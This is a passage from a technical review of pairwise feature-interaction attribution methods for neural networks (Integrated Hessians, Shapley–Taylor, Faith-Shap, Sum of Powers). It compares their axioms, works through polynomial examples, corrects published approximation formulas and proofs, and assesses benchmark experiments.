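The third option is to give up symmetry, using terms that Sum of Powers already computes. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn calculate each pair's value as the sum of two terms. The first is the part of feature i's Integrated Gradients attribution that the Shapley value assigns to feature j when x_i is held at its input value. The second is the same with i and j swapped. For x_1²x_2, the two terms are ⅔ and ⅓. If a user keeps them separate as Γ_12 and Γ_21, each row sums to its feature's Integrated Gradients attribution and the baseline test holds, but the matrix isn't symmetric.

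In contrasting their method with the Shapley–Taylor index, Janizek and colleagues acknowledge that interaction distribution stops a group's joint effect from going to smaller groups, but object that the index doesn't relate interactions to attributions. They call the choice between these two properties subjective. But the rows of the Shapley–Taylor matrix sum to Shapley values if each pair's value is divided equally, so the choice is about which attributions the matrix should break down. The Shapley value divides x_1²x_2 equally, so the three properties don't conflict in that case.

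Janizek and colleagues interpret Γ_ij in two ways, as the effect of combining two features and as an explanation of one feature's importance in terms of the other. The objection is a serious problem for the first interpretation, because combining the features in x_1x_2 adds 1 to the output but the pair gets only ½. It doesn't affect the second, because Integrated Gradients assigns half of the attribution φ_1 = x_1x_2/2 to x_1 itself. Integrated Hessians is therefore a reasonable choice for users of Integrated Gradients who want to break its attributions down further, but a poor measure of how much a combination adds.

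### The product of three features

The function x_1x_2x_3 is a pure interaction of three features, so every pairwise method has to assign its effect to pairs or single features. Integrated Hessians gives each feature 1/3² = 1/9 and each unordered pair 2/3² = 2/9. Sum of Powers gives each pair 2/(2 · 3) = 1/3.

For the Shapley-based methods, the mixed difference between two features is 1 when the third is present and 0 when it is absent. Each pair's value is therefore the weight that the method gives to the context containing the third feature:

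- Shapley–Taylor index: (2/3)/2 = 1/3
- Shapley interaction index: 1! · 0!/2! = 1/2
- Faith-Shap: 6 · 2! · 1!/4! = 1/2

The last calculation uses Tsai and colleagues' formula for pairs, in which a context T has the weight 6(|T| + 1)!(d − |T| − 1)!/(d + 1)!. Since each of the three pairs receives ½, completeness and symmetry require each of Faith-Shap's three main effects to be −1/6, so that 3 · ½ + 3 · (−1/6) = 1.

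| Method | Each unordered pair | Each single feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians, with or without augmentation | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of Powers | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1 |
| SHAP interaction values | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/2 |

For every method in the table except the Shapley interaction index, each feature gets 1/3 in total if each pair's value is split equally between its two features. The single-feature attributions therefore can't show which division is better. Faith-Shap and SHAP interaction values agree here, but they differ for a product of four features, where Faith-Shap gives each pair 3/10 and SHAP interaction values give it 1/3.

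Faith-Shap's negative main effects look odd, since no feature lowers the output by itself. They come from its aim of approximating the output for every set of features, not only the full set. Adding the values of all features and pairs present gives:

| Features present | True output | Integrated Hessians | Shapley–Taylor and Sum of Powers | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 1/9 | 0 | −1/6 |
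| Two | 0 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Over the six cases in which one or two of the three features are present, the squared errors add up to 0.63 for Integrated Hessians, 0.33 for both Shapley–Taylor and Sum of Powers, and 0.17 for Faith-Shap. Faith-Shap's −1/6 is thus a coefficient in the best approximation, not the effect of the feature alone.

### Unequal exponents

The product treats all its features alike, so it can't show whether a method responds to their different roles. For x_1²x_2 at (1, 1), Integrated Hessians gives feature 1 a main effect of 4/9, feature 2 a main effect of 1/9 and the pair 4/9. Every method that passes the baseline test gives the pair 1 and the features 0. Differences among those methods appear only with a third feature, as in x_1²x_2x_3 at (1, 1, 1):

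| Method | Pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} | Pair {2, 3} | Feature 1 | Features 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians, with or without augmentation | 1/4 each | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/16 each |
| Sum of Powers | 3/8 each | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 1/3 each | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/2 each | 1/2 | −1/6 | −1/6 each |

The gradient-based methods favour feature 1 because its exponent is larger. The Shapley-based methods give the same values as for x_1x_2x_3, because the two functions have the same output whenever every feature is 0 or 1.

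Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the gradient-based division more sophisticated. They find it intuitively wrong that the Shapley value gives both features of x_1¹⁰⁰x_2 equal credit. This argument is good for continuous features, since the output is far more sensitive to x_1 than to x_2, but weak for features that can only be on or off. For these, x_1² equals x_1, so x_1²x_2 and x_1x_2 agree on every input that can occur. Integrated Hessians still gives them different values, and the difference reflects only how the network behaves between 0 and 1.

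### A zero value doesn't rule out an interaction

The following function is a pure interaction of its two features:

f = x_1x_2 − (9/16)(x_1²x_2 + x_1x_2²)

At (1, 1), the output and the mixed difference are both 1 − 9/8 = −1/8. The monomial rule for Integrated Hessians gives

Γ_12 = 1/4 − (9/16)(2/9 + 2/9) = 0

Γ_11 = Γ_22 = 1/4 − (9/16)(4/9 + 1/9) = −1/16

The matrix is symmetric, and its four entries add up to −1/8, as completeness requires. But −(x_1 + x_2)/16, a function with no interaction between x_1 and x_2, has the same matrix.

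At the point (t, t) on the path, the mixed partial derivative is 1 − 9t/4, which is positive until t = 4/9 and negative afterwards. Weighted by −t ln t, the positive and negative parts cancel exactly. The mixed difference instead averages the derivative evenly over the whole square, where the negative values outweigh the positive ones.

Using the mixed difference instead doesn't solve the problem, because it can be zero when Integrated Hessians is not:

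| Function at (1, 1) | Mixed difference | Γ_12 + Γ_21 from Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|
| x_1x_2 − (9/16)(x_1²x_2 + x_1x_2²) | −1/8 | 0 |
| x_1²x_2 − x_1x_2 | 0 | −1/18 |
| x_1²x_2 − x_1x_2² | 0 | 0 |

Computing both values reveals the interaction in the first two functions but not in the third. The third function's interaction is visible at a different input, (1, ½), where the mixed difference is ¼. With more than two features, positive and negative interactions in larger groups can also cancel within a pair's value.

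### Which axiom singles out which method

Tsai and colleagues explain that the axioms that determine the Shapley value for single features allow more than one method for interactions, so each Shapley-based index needs a further requirement. Their "interaction symmetry" axiom is the same as symmetry preservation. It compares the values of two interchangeable features only across groups that contain neither of them. For pairs, this is the corrected form of the axiom that Janizek and colleagues published.

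*SHAP-IQ* (2023) sets out the definitions of the three main Shapley-based indices side by side. All three include linearity, null feature and symmetry preservation.

| Method | Further requirements |
|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | The recursive axiom, with Shapley values for single features |
| Shapley–Taylor index | Completeness and interaction distribution |
| Faith-Shap | Completeness, and values that give the best weighted least-squares approximation of v |

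Tsai and colleagues consider the recursive axiom and interaction distribution less natural than the original Shapley axioms, and prefer to obtain a single method by requiring faithfulness to the model. But faithfulness is also an added requirement, which limits the choice to methods that solve a particular kind of approximation problem. Completeness and the other axioms then determine the weights. Someone who wants main effects to describe features acting alone has no reason to accept that limit.

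The Shapley–Taylor index also depends on symmetry preservation. It gives equal weight to every order in which the features can be switched on, and *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that any other weighting of the orders also preserves completeness. For instance, using only the order 1, 2, 3 would assign all of x_1x_2x_3 to the pair {2, 3}. The paper leaves open whether every method that satisfies completeness and interaction distribution comes from some weighting of the orders.

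Sum of Powers and the Shapley–Taylor index both satisfy linearity, null feature, relabelling symmetry, completeness and interaction distribution, but they give different values for x_1²x_2x_3. This does not contradict the uniqueness theorem for Shapley–Taylor, which covers only methods that use the outputs v(T), computed with each feature set to either its input value or its baseline. Sum of Powers also uses gradients between those points.

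Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's uniqueness theorem for Integrated Hessians has counterparts for two other gradient-based methods, augmented Integrated Hessians and Sum of Powers. All three theorems follow from a general result that a method's rule for monomials determines its values for other functions if the method is linear and its values for a function's Taylor polynomials converge to its values for the function. Each theorem assumes the method's own rule for monomials, so it can't justify choosing that rule over another. Integrated Gradients has stronger support, because *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* includes a theorem of the same kind but also derives the method from axioms that don't prescribe how to divide a monomial. One of these axioms is that no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as features move from baseline to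 input.

If a method may give a value to every group of features, the Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap both return the pure interactions. They disagree only when they have to fit larger interactions into smaller groups, and several reasonable axioms for doing this conflict. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore doubt that there is one best method, and recommend choosing a method to suit the purpose. To search for strong interactions of a particular size, they suggest a method such as Shapley–Taylor or Sum of Powers, which moves larger effects only to groups of that size. To emphasise interactions of all sizes up to a limit, they suggest a method that applies an attribution method repeatedly, as Integrated Hessians does. They don't claim that their own proposals are the best of either kind, and suggest that weighting the exponents differently might improve Sum of Powers.

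## Computing the values, testing the axioms and reading the experiments

A computer has to approximate the integrals in the Integrated Hessians formulas, and the approximate values can violate axioms that the exact values satisfy. Completeness is a useful check because approximation errors easily break it. Interaction symmetry holds under almost any approximation, so a symmetric matrix is little evidence that the values are correct.

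### The calculation

The calculation for one prediction has six steps:

1. Choose the output f and the baseline x′.
2. If the network has kinks, replace them with smooth functions and use the smoothed network from here on.
3. Divide the straight path from x′ to x into n equal intervals, and compute the gradient and the Hessian at the midpoint of each.
4. For each pair i ≠ j, add up the mixed partial derivatives at the midpoints, each multiplied by the weight of its interval, then multiply the sum by Δ_iΔ_j.
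5. For each main effect, do the same with ∂_i∂_i f, then add the first-derivative term, which is Δ_i times a weighted sum of the slopes ∂_i f.
6. Compare the sum of all entries with f(x) − f(x′).

The weights are the integrals of −t ln t (for second derivatives) and −ln t (for first derivatives) over each interval. For the interval from a to b, they are

A(b) − A(a), where A(t) = t²/4 − (t²/2) ln t, for second derivatives

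B(b) − B(a), where B(t) = t − t ln t, for first derivatives

with A(0) = B(0) = 0.

A shortcut for step 5 is to subtract a feature's interactions from its Integrated Gradients attribution. But this makes every row sum correct by construction, so step 6 can no longer reveal errors in the interactions.

The choice of output in step 1 can create interactions. Suppose a sentiment classifier's score is 0 for the baseline and each of two negative words lowers it by 2, so the words don't interact in the score. A sigmoid turns the score into a probability of 0.5 with neither word, 0.119 with one and 0.018 with both, so the mixed difference of the probability is 0.018 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.5 = 0.28. The raw score is usually the better choice for studying how the network combines features.

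### The bias of the published sum

Janizek and colleagues approximate the two integrals in the double-integral formula separately, with k steps each. Their sum evaluates the Hessian at the right-hand end of every step:

Γ_ij ≈ Δ_iΔ_j Σ_ℓ Σ_p (ℓ/k)(p/k) ∂_j∂_i f(x′ + (ℓ/k)(p/k)Δ) / k², with ℓ and p running from 1 to k

The printed version has ∂f where ∂²f belongs. A more serious problem is that the weight (ℓ/k)(p/k) is always larger at the right-hand end of a step than inside it. For x_1x_2 at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the mixed partial derivative is 1 everywhere, so the sum is

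Γ_12 = ((k + 1)/2k)²

The correct value is 0.25. With 17 steps per integral, or 289 samples, the formula gives 0.280. The main effects have the same error, so the four entries add up to 1.12 instead of 1. The midpoint rule uses (ℓ − ½)/k instead of ℓ/k. These points average ½, so the result is exactly 0.25 for any k.

| Rule, for x_1x_2 | Samples | Γ_12 (exact: 0.25) | Sum of all entries (exact: 1) |
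|---|---|---|---|
| Right endpoints, k = 7 | 49 | 0.327 | 1.306 |
| Right endpoints, k = 17 | 289 | 0.280 | 1.121 |
| Midpoints, k = 7 | 49 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| Single integral with the weights above, n = 10 | 10 | 0.250 | 1.009 |

The error shrinks much faster with midpoints than with right endpoints as the number of samples grows, though midpoints aren't exact for every function. With 49 samples on x_1²x_2, where the correct interaction is 0.222, midpoints give 0.220 and right endpoints give 0.333.

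Janizek and colleagues report that fewer than 300 samples were enough for approximate completeness on every problem they tried, and around 50 usually sufficed. Those counts aren't reliable for code that implements the printed formula, which needs k = 201, or 40,401 terms, to get within 1% of the correct value for a simple product.

### Cost

Janizek and colleagues count the passes through the network that each method needs to compute all pairwise interactions among d features. By their count, their own method needs on the order of kd² passes with k points on the path, the two Shapley-based indices need 2^d·d², and ArchDetect and Contextual Decomposition need d².

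The first two counts are higher than necessary. Automatic differentiation can compute a whole row of the Hessian with one extra backward pass through the gradient, so k points need about kd row computations. The Shapley-based indices need only the 2^d outputs v(T), because the same outputs serve every pair. With 50 points, the comparison is:

| Features | Row computations for Integrated Hessians | Predictions for exact Shapley-based values |
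|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 500 | 25,000 | about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |

Computing a row takes several times as much compute as a prediction, so exact Shapley-based values are feasible for ten features but not for 500. Sampling the contexts makes them feasible for larger inputs, but it estimates a different quantity from Integrated Hessians. For the pair in x_1x_2, the exact Shapley–Taylor value is 1 and the exact Integrated Hessians value is ½, so Sarpong and Commey are wrong to describe the Shapley–Taylor index as a sampling approximation of Integrated Hessians.

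In the timing experiment, Janizek and colleagues explained 1,000 inputs to a five-layer SoftPlus network with 128 units per layer, using 5, 50 and 500 features. They approximated the Shapley interaction index from 200 random samples. With 500 features this computation didn't finish, and they estimated that the full run would take about 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians also became faster than several of the heuristic methods as the number of features grew, even though those methods need fewer passes in theory.

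The speed advantage over Shapley-based methods follows from the pass counts, while the advantage over the heuristics depends more on the software. Janizek and colleagues attribute the latter to the ease of computing Hessians in parallel on a GPU, and call the separate forward passes of other methods "non-trivial to parallelize". But predictions for different inputs can run as one batch. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) does this for LENS, a detector that uses only predictions, and processes all 1,225 pairs of 50 features in about four minutes.

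### Numerical tests of the axioms

| Test | What to compute | What a failure can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Σ_i Σ_j Γ_ij − [f(x) − f(x′)] | Too few steps, missing curvature at kinks, jumps in the output |
| Row sums | Σ_j Γ_ij − φ_i for every i | The same errors, including those that cancel in the total |
| Interaction symmetry | The largest \|Γ_ij − Γ_ji\| | Indexing mistakes, a result that depends on the order of differentiation |
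| Symmetry preservation | Differences between the values of two duplicated features | Dependence on feature order or on the network's weights, sampling error |
| Linearity | Γ(af + bg) − aΓ(f) − bΓ(g) | Squaring, absolute values, rescaling of each matrix |

The symmetry test is weak because automatic differentiation returns a symmetric Hessian at each point, apart from rounding. Any weighted sum of these Hessians is also symmetric, however few points are used. For x_1x_2 with k = 1, the published formula gives 1 for every entry of Γ. These values are four times too large, but they pass the test because Γ equals its transpose exactly. An all-zero Hessian also passes the test.

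A more informative symmetry test uses finite differences. One changes x_j slightly at several points on the path, measures the effect on a separately computed φ_i, adds up the results to get Γ_ij, and repeats this with i and j swapped. The two results come from different predictions and gradients, so their agreement is evidence of symmetry. On a ReLU network, very small changes would again give zero.

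Completeness detects more errors, but they can cancel. Consider

f = ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) + 1 − ReLU(1 − x_3 − x_4)

at an input of ones with a zero baseline. The output rises by 2. Automatic differentiation gives a Hessian of zeros, which leaves main effects of 0.153 for features 1 and 2 and 0.847 for features 3 and 4. They add up to exactly 2, so the matrix passes the completeness and symmetry tests with every interaction missing. The row sums expose the error, because each feature's attribution is ½.

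A test of symmetry preservation needs two features that are interchangeable in the model. One way to create them is to keep the trained model fixed and replace its input x_i with (x_a + x_b)/2, where a and b have the same input and baseline values as the original feature. This is safer than copying a column of the data and retraining, because the new network may use the copies differently. After the replacement, Γ_aa should equal Γ_bb, and Γ_ka should equal Γ_kb for every other feature k. For Integrated Hessians, Γ_ka + Γ_kb should also equal the original Γ_ki, and the four entries for a and b should add up to the original Γ_ii.

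One can test linearity by computing the values for two trained networks, f and g, and for a combination such as 2f − g, with the same baseline and integration points in all three runs. As with symmetry, a sum with too few integration steps still passes, because every fixed weighted sum of Hessians is linear in the model.

None of these tests shows that a network contains no interactions when the matrix has none. A finite difference from Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, provides a cheap cross-check. It compares feature i with all the other features as a block:

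Q_i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at baseline) − f(x′ with feature i at input) + f(x′)

If Q_i isn't zero, feature i interacts with at least one other feature. The check works on ReLU networks and needs only 2d + 2 predictions to cover all d features. In the example above, Q_i is 1 for features 1 and 2 and −1 for features 3 and 4, although the computed interactions are all zero. The size of Q_i needn't match the Integrated Hessians values, and, as with any mixed difference, a zero doesn't rule out an interaction.

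### How many steps a smoothed network needs

Janizek and colleagues prove a bound on the number of integration steps for a network with one unit, SoftPlus_β(w_1x_1 + … + w_dx_d). Keeping the error to at most ε requires on the order of dβ²/ε steps, treating the weights and path length as constants. The theorem supports their claim that a smoother network, with a smaller β, is easier to integrate.

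The printed proof doesn't establish this. It compares the sum over right endpoints with the sum over left endpoints. If the integrand only rises or only falls along the path, the exact integral lies between the two sums, so their difference bounds the error. Most terms appear in both sums and cancel, and the proof arrives at a bound proportional to

(2k − 1)/k

This factor is 1.5 for k = 2 and 1.99 for k = 100, so taking more steps never shrinks the bound. The final line also has k where ε should be.

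The factor comes from a wrong normalisation. A double sum with k steps in each direction must be divided by k², but the proof divides one of its two sums by only k. After the correction, 2k − 1 uncancelled terms remain at each end, so the factor becomes (2k − 1)/k². This is less than 2/k, so the error shrinks as k grows, and the stated order follows from the rest of the argument.

The proof also omits the weight t (the fraction of the way to the input) that multiplies every second derivative in the off-diagonal formula, and the normalisation doesn't repair this gap. With a zero baseline, the second derivative of SoftPlus decreases steadily along the path. Once multiplied by t, it starts at zero, rises and then falls, so the exact integral need not lie between the two sums.

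A different argument closes this gap for interactions. The error of a k-step sum is at most the integrand's total rise and fall, divided by k. The second derivative of SoftPlus is never more than β/4 and t is never more than 1, so the rise and fall together are at most β|w_iw_j|/2. Applying this to both integrals gives

error in Γ_ij ≤ β|w_iw_jΔ_iΔ_j|/k

On the order of β/ε steps per integral are therefore enough for one interaction, which is better than the published bound when β is at least 1. But the published double sum uses k² samples, so the number of Hessians can grow as β². The theorem also covers only a single entry, and Janizek and colleagues note that the bound gains another factor of d² for the completeness error of the whole matrix.

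They tested deeper networks with random weights and 5 or 10 hidden layers of 50 units. For ten random inputs with 100 features, they measured the completeness error at up to 200 interpolation points for β = 1, 5, 10 and 20. The error fell faster with smaller β, especially in the ten-layer network. These results may not hold for trained networks, because training can make a network's output change much more sharply than random weights do.

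### The experiments of Janizek and colleagues

#### Remove and Retrain

The main accuracy test uses artificial data with known interactions. Janizek and colleagues drew ten independent features from a standard normal distribution and chose 20 of the 45 possible pairs. The label was a weighted sum of 20 terms, one for each chosen pair, with random weights that added up to 1. They repeated the experiment with five kinds of term: tanh(x_i + x_j), cos(x_i + x_j), x_ix_j, max(x_i, x_j) and min(x_i, x_j). A three-layer ReLU network with 64 units per layer explained more than 99% of the variance in the label.

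Each method then ranked the interactions for every sample. To remove an interaction, the experimenters multiplied its term in the label by random noise, then retrained the network five times and measured the error. A method scores well if removing its highest-ranked interactions makes the error rise quickly. Integrated Hessians beat ArchDetect, Neural Interaction Detection, Contextual Decomposition and the Hessian at the input for all five kinds of term. It performed about as well as the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley–Taylor index.

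The experimenters altered the labels because removing both features of a pair would also remove their main effects. But altering the labels also destroys main effects for every kind of term except the product. For example, if x_j is 0, tanh(x_i + x_j) equals tanh(x_i), and its mixed difference relative to a zero baseline is zero, but multiplying the term by noise still destroys the effect of x_i. A method therefore scores well on the benchmark by finding the terms with the largest total contribution, which aren't always those with the largest interaction.

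For products, the result mostly reflects how the methods scale their values. Suppose the network has learned the label exactly and a term is cx_ix_j. With a zero baseline, Integrated Hessians gives cx_ix_j/4, so it ranks the terms by cx_ix_j, the quantity that the experiment destroys. The Hessian at the input gives c and ArchDetect gives c², so their rankings are the same for every sample and ignore the sizes of x_i and x_j. Neural Interaction Detection also uses one ranking for the whole data set. Multiplying each Hessian entry by x_ix_j would make its ranking identical to that of Integrated Hessians, but the entries would still not satisfy completeness.

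#### Choice of baseline

Janizek and colleagues repeated the product experiment with four choices of baseline: each feature's minimum, one random point, many random points from the features' ranges, and many points from the training data. Averaging over many baselines worked better than using either single baseline, and averaging over training points worked best.

This outcome also follows from the design. Against a single baseline, the value for a term is c(x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j)/4. The training features are independent and have mean zero, so averaging over them again gives cx_ix_j/4, which produces the ideal ranking for this benchmark. A single zero baseline would give the same values, but it wasn't one of the four choices. The experiment shows that the baseline matters, but it gives little reason to prefer averaging when a natural single baseline exists.

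#### Randomisation checks

These checks test whether the values depend on what the network has learned. Janizek and colleagues used data with five independent normal features and a label equal to the weighted sum of all ten pairwise products, with coefficients between 1 and 10. They compared the interactions of a trained tanh network with those of a network with random weights and a network trained on shuffled labels. The rank correlation was 0 in both comparisons.

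A useful method must pass this test, but the test is easy. In this task the Hessian at the input should pass too, since its entries are close to the coefficients for the trained network and unrelated to them for the other two networks.

#### Language and medical examples

For language, Janizek and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on film reviews (validation accuracy 0.91) and compared it with a small convolutional network (0.82). DistilBERT rated "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, and the convolutional network rated it as negative with 97.6%. With 256 samples per explanation, Integrated Hessians gave a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT, and mostly negative interactions in the convolutional network.

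The comparison is suggestive, but the colour scales in the published plots run to ±0.4 for DistilBERT and only ±0.0015 for the convolutional network, so the second plot magnifies interactions that are almost zero. Max pooling could be part of the reason they are so small, since automatic differentiation misses the interactions at its kinks.

They attribute the positive interactions between negative adjectives to saturation. DistilBERT's confidence in a negative rating rose only from 0.9981 for "a bad movie" to 0.9984 for "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". If the explained output is a probability, converting the score to a probability could produce positive interactions even if the adjectives don't interact in the score, as in the earlier two-word example.

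These examples show what the values look like in use, but they have no known correct answers. The paper acknowledges that many other word interactions were less intuitive, and suggests that training data or interactions among more than two words might explain them.

A medical example comes closer to a test against outside evidence. A network predicted how leukaemia cells would respond to pairs of drugs, using 12,362 samples and 1,235 features. Integrated Hessians showed a strong negative interaction between Venetoclax and Artemisinin, and external data supported it (p = 0.00023). The agreement supports the network and the method together, for one pair of drugs.

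### Independent evaluations

The most direct independent evidence comes from Gao and Sun, who tested how well several methods rank feature pairs on twelve functions whose interactions are known. They used 10,000 rows and 32 repetitions for each function. Recall@15 is the share of truly interacting pairs that appear in a method's top 15, and average precision measures the quality of the whole ranking.

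| Method | Model | Recall@15 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | SoftPlus network | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Hessians | Same network | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | Same network | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Archipelago | Reference implementation | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| SHAP-IQ | Reference implementation | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Faith-Shap | Reference implementation | 0.56 | 0.49 |

The first three rows are a fair comparison because the methods explain the same networks. They confirm that Integrated Hessians finds interactions much better than Neural Interaction Detection. The other rows are harder to interpret because their results could reflect differences in the models or sampling as well as differences between the definitions.

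The benchmark ranks pairs for a whole model, so it doesn't test how a method divides a single prediction. It also counts a pair as true if both features appear in the same term of the formula, however weak their interaction is. Gao and Sun calculate that in the ten functions from older benchmarks, 40 of the 104 true pairs have a strength below 2% of the function's standard deviation.

They also separate whether a method describes a model correctly from whether the interaction is real. On French motor insurance data, they trained two models of the same kind on separate halves of the training rows. The strongest interaction in the first model was between a vehicle's age and its brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of the pattern. The fifth strongest was between age and region, and the second model reproduced 3%. An interaction attribution could satisfy every axiom and still report the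 interaction between age and region, which would be faithful to the first model because that model does contain it.

Di Cecco reaches a related conclusion by penalizing interactions during training. On a house-price data set, a weak penalty removed 91% of the network's interactions, measured by the average of Q_i², while the mean squared error rose only from 0.370 to 0.378. Across 20 runs on four data sets, the size of a feature's interactions before the penalty took effect poorly predicted how much of them remained at the end (the rank correlation averaged 0.25 and ranged from −0.26 to 0.81). Both measurements use Q_i, so these experiments don't test Integrated Hessians, but they suggest that a large interaction isn't necessarily needed for accurate predictions.

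#### The H-Sets comparison

Mehrotra and colleagues evaluated H-Sets on four image classifiers and two data sets, ImageNet and the bird photograph collection CUB. Their main comparison includes Integrated Gradients, Archipelago and MoXI, a method based on interactions between image patches. It leaves out Integrated Hessians, which they describe as computationally demanding. The test, called ROAD, replaces the most important pixels with noisy estimates from their surroundings and measures how fast accuracy falls, with higher scores for faster falls.

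H-Sets had the highest score in all eight cases. But it starts each group of pixels from the one with the highest Integrated Gradients attribution, and the paper's own ablation shows how much this matters:

| Data and network | H-Sets | H-Sets with random starting pixels | MoXI | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
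| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| CUB, VGG | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| CUB, ResNet | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| CUB, DenseNet | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| CUB, MobileNet | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

With random starting pixels, H-Sets falls below MoXI in every case, and below plain Integrated Gradients on three of the four CUB networks. Its lead therefore depends on an attribution method that doesn't measure interactions. The score for MobileNet on ImageNet stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 as the Hessian threshold changed from 0.1 to 0.8, which also gives little sign that interaction strength drives the result.

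H-Sets is also slow. It took 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet image, depending on the network, compared with 8 to 14 seconds for Archipelago and at most 0.25 seconds for Integrated Gradients.

### Whether the experiments isolate an axiom

None of these experiments isolates the effect of satisfying an axiom, because the methods also differ in other ways, such as how they scale their values, whether they explain one prediction or a whole model, and how much sampling error they have. LENS performs as well as Integrated Hessians on the same networks, although its score is a squared quantity that satisfies neither completeness nor linearity.

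Gao and Sun ran the closest thing to a controlled test in this literature. They removed the division by total variation from Friedman and Popescu's statistic and kept the fitted tree models and the evaluation grid the same. Recall@15 rose from 0.48 to 0.88. The experiment isolates the effect of this normalisation, but neither version of the statistic is complete or linear.

There is no evidence on whether interaction symmetry should be required, because every method in the experiments of Janizek and colleagues gives symmetric values. They left out Deep Feature Interaction Maps, the only method in their list that can give asymmetric values, because it doesn't apply to continuous data.

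Benchmarks that only rank pairs couldn't detect the effect of completeness or symmetry, even with more methods. SHAP interaction values rank the pairs exactly as the Shapley interaction index does, although only the former are complete. Making a matrix symmetric by averaging it with its transpose doesn't change a ranking of unordered pairs either. A test would have to use the size of the values, the main effects or the order of the features. To test completeness, one could ask people to predict the output from the reported values. To test symmetry, one could ask them which of two features the model can do without, and see whether a symmetric or a directed explanation leads to better answers.
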